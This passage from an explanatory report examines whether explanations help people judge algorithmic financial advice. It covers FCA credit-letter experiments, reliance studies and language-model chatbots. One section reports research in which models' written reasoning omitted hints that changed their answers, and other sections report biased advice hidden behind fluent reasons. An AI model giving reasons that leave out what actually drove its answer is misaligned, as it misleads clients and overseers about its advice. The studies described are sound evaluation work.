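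One flagged client is the 50-year-old from the last section, who has two months' cash. The tree puts him at 40%, which means the standard portfolio, and the network puts him at 64%. His adviser asks what he did in earlier market falls, and he says he sold everything in 2020 and waited two years to buy back. The adviser can now recommend the cautious portfolio for a reason the client gave and can dispute. If the conversation reveals no such reason, the adviser should keep the tree's recommendation. Buijsman proposes this supporting role for opaque systems.

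The arrangement fails if advisers treat the flag as the answer and use the conversation only to justify it. The firm can check its records for this by counting how often advisers change a recommendation after a flag and reading their written reasons. If they side with the network in 95 of the 100 cases, they are probably deferring to it.

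## Do people judge a decision better when it is explained to them?

The tree's advantage over the network depends on how Maria and her adviser use it. An explanation could help her understand the model well enough to say what it would predict for someone else. It could also make her trust the model more, help her notice when it is wrong about her, or lead her to a better portfolio. Studies often mix these four outcomes, although one can improve while another gets worse. If the firm's records show four months of cash when Maria has nine, a clear explanation of the tree could increase her trust in a recommendation she ought to dispute.

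### Five credit card applications

*Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults judged five invented credit card applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's details and a letter from the lender, imagined being the applicant, and accepted or challenged the lender's decision. They knew that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

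The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of letter. The data-only letter listed everything available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, and warned that the algorithm didn't always use all of it. The features letter listed only what the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each item was and whether it helped or hurt. The combined letter added sources and averages to the features letter. The fourth letter added the exact decision rule to the combined letter, for example that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the past two years.

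The algorithm was a decision tree that the researchers had trained on real credit files to predict missed payments. People who saw the rule were reading a short, faithful path through an interpretable model, much like the one Maria's adviser would show her, so a misleading post hoc explanation can't account for the results.

Two of the five decisions were right, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the letter listed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm gave too much weight to a single debt collection account and refused a person earning £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table shows the share of people who judged each decision correctly after the data-only letter, and how many percentage points that share differed by after each of the other letters.

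| Decision | Data only | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based too much on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The last two letters differ only in whether they include the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Adding the rule made people 12 points worse at spotting overreliance on one feature, 5 points worse at spotting the ignored income and 2 points worse at spotting wrong data. It had no measurable effect on their judgement of correct decisions.

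Even so, people felt better informed when they were given the rule, so a firm that asked its customers whether they liked the letters would have chosen one of the worse ones. Of those who saw only the data, 72% were confident they could challenge a wrong decision and 62% thought they had enough information. With the rule, these figures rose to 76% and 78%.

The effect on understanding was mixed. Of those who saw the rule, 85% could name the most important feature, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. But only 34% could say that the algorithm was for flagging risky applications for staff to review, compared with 46%. The wording may partly explain this, since the letter said the tool never rejected anyone alone, but the rule for refused applicants ended with an instruction to reject the application.

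To succeed with a challenge, an applicant also needs the right reason, and the letters said that the lender would reconsider only for a valid one. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of the people who rightly challenged a decision could also identify what had gone wrong. For wrong data, 69% could after the data-only letter and 80% after the features letter. For ignored income, 61% could after the data-only letter and 41% after the features letter. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged shows that the features letter raises the proportion who did both from about 63% to 75% for wrong data, but lowers it from about 31% to 16% for ignored income.

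### Why the rule may have misled people

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that errors are easier to see when there is less to read. For the applicant with wrong data, the false debt collection account stood out more in the features letter, which had one row, than in the data-only letter, which had six. The second is that an explanation of the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. An applicant with one debt collection account can confirm that one is more than 0.5, feel that she has checked the decision, and accept it.

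The second hypothesis fits both the harm from adding the rule and the rise in confidence, but the researchers did not design the experiment to test either hypothesis. A simpler difference between the letters could explain much of the gap between the data-only letter and the rest. The data-only letter showed the applicant's income of £280,000 beside the average of £43,166. The other letters, including the combined one, left income out of their tables because the algorithm hadn't used it, so people had to find it in the applicant's profile and notice that the letter omitted it. This difference can't explain why adding the rule did further harm.

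The 82% is also less impressive than it looks, because three of the four refusals were mistaken. Someone who agreed with the acceptance and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%. Although 94% of people accepted the correct refusal, it was an easy case, since the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her credit limit. A real lender presumably gets most refusals right, including many close ones. The experiment included no close case of a correct refusal, so in practice the data-only letter might lead people to challenge many decisions that were right.

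The applicants were invented, the model was much simpler than a real lender's, and there was only one example of each error. Every group was given some explanation, because the researchers thought they would learn little from asking people to judge decisions with no information. The results therefore compare explanations with each other and can't show whether any of them is better than none.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

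*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported earlier experiments that found the same problem with a different kind of readable model. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight features, while others saw a black box.

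People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have made better estimates by simply copying the model.

The team then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, although the reason for the error was on their screen. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

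Two changes removed the difference. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected its errors about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some people saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than people who saw no warning, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers think the formula had overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment.

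The third experiment also affects how other studies should be read. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations of loan decisions. It asked people to judge each application on their own before seeing the AI's advice, a two-stage design it describes as widely adopted. If making their own judgement first protects people from the harm, experiments with this design may miss harm that occurs when a client sees the model's answer first.

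### Too much trust and too little

A good explanation should make people follow a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. People can also ignore a model that is right. Some researchers have found that some people rely less on an algorithm than on a person even when the algorithm performs better, while other researchers have found the opposite preference. In the apartment study, relabelling the black box as a "human expert" did not significantly change how closely people followed it.

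Recent experiments suggest that explanations do little to stop people from rejecting an AI's correct answers or accepting its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they got 48.8% right and felt more confident. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better to copy it, but they didn't do so even with an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, but overall accuracy hardly changed. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

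*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people judging loan applications relied more on the AI when it reported high confidence. Relying on it more is sensible if the confidence is well calibrated, but Maria's adviser has reason to be careful about quoting 71% to her.

People's opinions of advice are a poor guide to how they act on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Some of them decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

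### When the advice is about investments

Investment advice can change behaviour more than that. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an invented pension balance among eleven products. They then showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and let them revise their choice. Half of the employees also saw a short paragraph of reasons for the portfolio. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio did in a simulation.

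Of the 400 people, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation they had seen. On average, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. The recommendation changed how much risk they took, but made no detectable difference to their return per unit of risk. This suggests that the firm's choice between its two networks could change how much risk Maria takes, even if she is free to ignore the advice.

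Adding reasons to the advice had no statistically reliable effect on its influence, which was an estimated 32% without them and 41% with them. The standard errors leave room for anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 20 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that reasons make no difference. Some participants were also overconfident in their own choices. After the task, 27% thought their original portfolio had offered a higher return for less risk than the AI's, but the researchers calculated that this was true of only 3%.

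Deo (2021), in *The Under-appreciated Regulatory Challenges posed by Algorithms in FinTech*, compared the two remedies from earlier sections. He built a robo-adviser, a program that profiles clients and recommends investments, and showed it to 105 people, mostly in India. Of these, 51 saw explanations taken directly from a readable model, and the other 54 saw explanations of a black box produced by surrogate models. On the most detailed diagrams, which showed how each answer affected a client's risk category, 67% of the first group answered questions correctly, compared with 34% of the second, whose diagrams came from surrogates that had blurred the patterns.

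Both groups could follow a decision tree, with 77% and 83% answering correctly, but only 3% and 6% chose it as the most useful explanation. People may not value the explanation they understand best, perhaps because a tree that is easy to follow seems to tell them little. When Deo asked people whether the explanations made them trust the system, 61% of the first group and 55% of the second agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

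These results are weak evidence of whether the explanations helped anyone. Deo recruited people partly through his own contacts, and the session took 45 minutes on average. Every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. In one diagram, funds in the "moderately high risk" class appeared to be expensive and have low returns. Deo expected people who studied it carefully to avoid those funds, but he didn't test whether they did. He measured understanding and stated trust, but an adviser would most like to know how explanations affect people's choices.

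*Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell on robo-advisers, in which feature-based explanations sometimes increased people's trust without helping them understand the recommendation. A firm could provide such explanations to satisfy a transparency rule and end up with clients who are easier to persuade.

### What would help Maria notice a mistake?

To notice a wrong fact, Maria needs a short list of the facts the model used, with her own values beside them. The path through the tree gives her that list. The FCA experiment supports this, though the short list raised the share of people who challenged the wrong data by only two points. Its larger benefit was that more of them could say what was wrong.

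To notice a bad rule, she needs to see what the model left out. If she saw a list that included her husband's salary and her record of holding shares through 2008 and 2020, she might ask why neither counted. The tree's path shows only that she is over 55 with under six months' cash, which is true, and she may not question it further. Even a full list of the firm's data would omit anything the firm never collected, so the adviser also has to ask her what is missing.

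If the firm could send only one of these lists, the better choice would depend on which errors the firm makes. In the FCA's figures, readers of the features letter caught 2 more errors in 100 when the data was wrong, but 6 or 11 fewer when the rule was bad, depending on the kind of bad rule. If the two kinds are equally common, readers of the features letter would catch more errors overall only when wrong data causes more than about four fifths of the firm's errors.

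Maria would probably find a bad rule harder to spot than the people in the experiment did. An income of £280,000 clearly matters for repaying a credit card, but it is much less obvious whether age and savings are good reasons to expect someone to panic.

The adviser can give Maria both lists, and the apartment experiments suggest an order. He could first show her everything the firm knows about her, ask what is missing and how she behaved in past crashes, and let her say which portfolio she would choose. He would then show her the tree's prediction and the two facts behind it. None of these studies tested this sequence with investment clients, but a firm could test it cheaply by planting errors in practice cases and counting how many people find them. Under the Consumer Duty, firms are already expected to test their communications where appropriate.

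### Can professionals use a rule better than clients?

One could reply that readable rules are mainly for advisers, auditors and ombudsmen, who have more training and time than clients and can compare one case with many others. The apartment study supports this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their trick apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. So the same formula that hindered people judging one apartment at a time helped the researchers examine the model.

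But training alone may not be enough. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice about 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. The experiment tested human oversight rather than readable rules, but it gives little reason to expect a loan officer reviewing cases one by one to notice a bad model.

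An auditor checking the rule that refused the applicant earning £180,000 can pull the records of everyone with one debt collection account and a high income, and see how many of those who got credit elsewhere missed payments, so she doesn't have to judge from a single letter whether the rule seems reasonable. Like the client, an ombudsman sees one case at a time, but he can ask the firm for such a comparison and hear the client's objections to it. Maria's adviser meets enough clients to notice that the tree keeps flagging people who held on in 2020, provided he asks them and the firm records their answers.

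Auditors can test black boxes in a similar way. *Operationalizing algorithmic explainability in the context of risk profiling* (Krishnan, Deo and Sontakke, 2019) proposes a toolkit for regulators who can't see a robo-adviser's code. The firm supplies a sample of clients' answers and the risk categories it gave those clients. The regulator then trains surrogate models on this sample to explain the category of any client it wants to check. This would help a regulator find suspicious patterns, but with the tree, an auditor can read the actual rule and test it directly.

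## Can a language model explain its own financial advice?

Suppose Maria skips the adviser and asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT how much of her savings to hold in shares. It recommends 40% and gives as its reasons that she is 58, plans to retire in four years and has only four months' expenses in cash. The firm's network gave her only "71%", so she could tell that an explanation was missing. The chatbot always gives reasons, so she may not think to ask whether those facts really produced the 40%.

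A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time and feeding the longer text back in. The "40%" comes from billions of weights applied to everything Maria typed. The same weights then produce the sentence about her cash, with "40%" now part of the text. That sentence is a prediction of what should follow "40%", not a record of how the network arrived at the figure. If someone changed the figure to 60% before the program continued, it would probably write reasons for 60%.

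Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to explain the answer than an explanation written afterward, because it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer. But Maria's original message is also part of that text, so a detail in it can change the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning.

### What written reasoning leaves out

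Researchers test for such omissions by adding hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, in a study that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

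Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The average was 53.9% when the hint appealed to someone's opinion. The financial equivalent would be a model that recommends a riskier portfolio because Maria mentioned that her brother strongly favors shares, but leaves his opinion out of its explanation.

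In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints about 87.5% of the time in their separate "thinking" text but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. An auditor who can read the thinking text may therefore find influences that a client who reads only the answer would miss.

These rates are rough. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, and the questions came from academic tests rather than requests for advice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair, since a short account can be accurate but incomplete, though Maria would still want to know what it left out.

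Other researchers ask whether a model's stated reasons help people predict what it will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that does. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations improved people's predictions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. This is consistent with the hint experiments, because a model's reasons may describe its usual behaviour fairly well and still omit the unusual detail that changed one answer.

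Maria can try a version of this test herself. If the chatbot's explanation is that it would have recommended 50% with six months' cash, she can open a new conversation, change only the cash figure and see what it recommends. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same standard, counting a stated change as faithful only if making that change flips the model's prediction.

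Stated reasons can fail such checks on financial data too. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked three language models how a borrower's debt-to-income ratio affects repayment. All three answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely, but one model's Shapley values showed high ratios counting in the borrower's favour. Shapley values can also mislead, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate the model but doesn't prove that its answer was false.

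### How good the advice is, and what changes it

There is no agreed correct portfolio to judge a chatbot's advice against, so in *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared it with economists' standard theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, gave these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. Most would move closer to the theory than they are now. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they would hold fewer shares as they aged past 45.

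The advice also had systematic faults. It favoured round numbers, let portfolios drift with the market, and had people who lost their jobs cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

The team then added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, which arguably shouldn't change the advice. GPT-5.2 recommended investing more in diversified share funds when the label was male. The gender label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Race labels made essentially no difference.

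A model can also mention many relevant facts while relying mainly on one. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models recommend portfolios, with written reasons, for 1,000 invented clients. They then fitted simpler models to the recommendations to find which facts predicted them. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income had little weight. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly. Ross and Lo warn that each recommendation can look plausible on its own, so reading a few of them won't reveal the problem.

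Relying on the client's statement matters more because people's statements change. An American survey asked 3,712 people the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven recent models the details of 800 of the surveyed households and changed only the risk answer. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

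Three rewordings of the prompt, including one in which the client describes herself in the first person, changed the average effect of the risk answer by at most 2.5 points. This shows that the dependence on the risk answer isn't specific to one phrasing, but a reworded prompt may still produce a different portfolio.

Some of the movement is legitimate, since a financial crisis happened between the two surveys and advisers are supposed to consider a client's attitude to risk. But a client who ticks the neighbouring box by mistake can get a very different portfolio, with an equally fluent explanation.

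Bakshi and colleagues tried warning the models that the answer was unreliable. This made most of the models less sensitive to it, but it also raised the recommended stock holding for clients who had refused to take any risk from 4% to 22%. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average, but by only 1.9 points if the model first asked about the change and the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement. The models still followed changes that clients confirmed. Real clients won't always reply as clearly as the scripted ones did.

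### Who uses these tools, and what protects them

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, reports a survey of 5,026 UK adults from April 2026. Of those who do any personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% use AI to help. Among all adults, 26% agree that tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagree. Among people who use AI for their finances, 57% agree. People seem to distinguish clarity from truth, since 75% of AI users trust AI to explain things clearly but only 23% trust it to avoid misleading information. *The Mills Review* still warns that some may treat a fluent answer as a reliable one.

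Only 40% of adults know that they have no formal recourse if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice goes wrong. In Britain, regulated advice begins when a firm makes a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, which requires FCA authorisation. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. An explanation of how shares and cash differ is guidance, while "hold 40% in shares, because you are 58 and retire in four years" would be advice if it came from Maria's adviser. Mills finds that general-purpose models can make such personal recommendations while operating outside the FCA's remit, and recommends that the FCA review this within three to six months. Until this changes, a chatbot could give Maria something very like advice, but she would have no suitability report and no ombudsman to complain to.

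The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers AI agents, which can move money or make investments as well as provide information. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to back those disclaimers with safeguards. A company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider.

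Regulated firms must give customers the information they need. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they are handing over. These are sensible things to communicate, but Maria wouldn't learn from a disclaimer that the advice may be wrong that a single answer about risk had determined most of it.

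### Letting the language model write only the letter

Language models are better at simplifying text than at explaining their own recommendations. In *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), FCA researchers had two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, define financial terms in simple language. Experts on the FCA's staff rated over 90% of the definitions at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, including accuracy. The best definitions suited readers aged about 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the originals.

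A firm could have a readable model or a fixed calculation produce the recommendation, and use the language model only to put it into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) calls this role a translator, as opposed to an autonomous explainer that has to infer the reasons itself.

Maria's firm would run its tree and give the language model a short record: 58 years old, four months' cash, 160 of 250 similar clients sold, cautious portfolio. The firm could add a planning calculation. If Maria spends £2,000 a month and has £8,000 in cash, she needs £4,000 more to cover six months, which would take 16 months to save at £250 a month. The language model would use these figures to write the letter.

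The firm can now check the letter against the record. A program can confirm that each number comes from it and that the letter names the right portfolio, and an adviser can look for details about Maria that the firm never supplied.

Checking the numbers isn't enough, because a sentence can be false even when every number in it comes from the record. "Of the 250 clients who sold, 160 were like you" is false because 300 clients sold, and 250 is the number in Maria's group. "Your low savings would make you sell" presents a correlation as a cause. "Clients like you sold last time" leaves out the 90 who didn't. The firm can reduce these risks by using preset wording for the few sentences the argument depends on and letting the language model write the rest.

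Follow-up questions are harder to control. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that puts Shapley values into words for a refused borrower, telling him that his credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision". He can't do much with this unless he knows the scale and the baseline. When he asks about a higher income, the chatbot replies that the outcome would still depend on his credit score and debt. To answer him properly, the system would have to run the credit model again with the higher income. Maria's firm can easily do this with the tree, which gives 13% for two more months of cash. But the reply also has to warn her that saving may not make her any less likely to sell, and a friendly summary could easily leave that out.

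Even an accurate letter may not help people choose. In their second pilot, Ahmed and colleagues asked people to pick a savings account after reading a page of questions and answers, using a chatbot, or both. Those who had only the chatbot chose worse, including those who used it a lot. The chatbot only let people select from prepared questions, so a modern one might do better. Still, a firm should test its clients' decisions as well as the content of its letters.

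### Is a reason useful if the model didn't use it?

One could reply that Maria doesn't need to know how the chatbot arrived at 40%. It told her that with four months' cash and retirement four years away, she might have to sell shares at a bad time. She can check this argument, just as she can check the reasons of an adviser who decided on a hunch. If her adviser confirms the argument with a planning calculation and would give the same advice without the chatbot, the argument becomes his own reason for the advice, and it hardly matters that it came from a chatbot.

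This is a good case for treating a chatbot's reasons as suggestions to check, but a weaker one for relying on them. The chatbot could probably write an equally sensible argument for 60%, based on a long retirement, inflation and her husband's salary, and a sound argument for one portfolio doesn't show that it is better than the other. Maria would learn more by asking for the best case for each and taking both to her adviser.

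Checking a chatbot's reasons also can't reveal an influence that those reasons leave out. Suppose a man with Maria's age, savings and plans asks the same question, and the chatbot recommends 45% because he mentioned that he is a man. He and Maria could each check every fact in their own answer and find nothing wrong. To discover the difference, someone has to send the same request with only the label changed, as Choukhmane and colleagues did.
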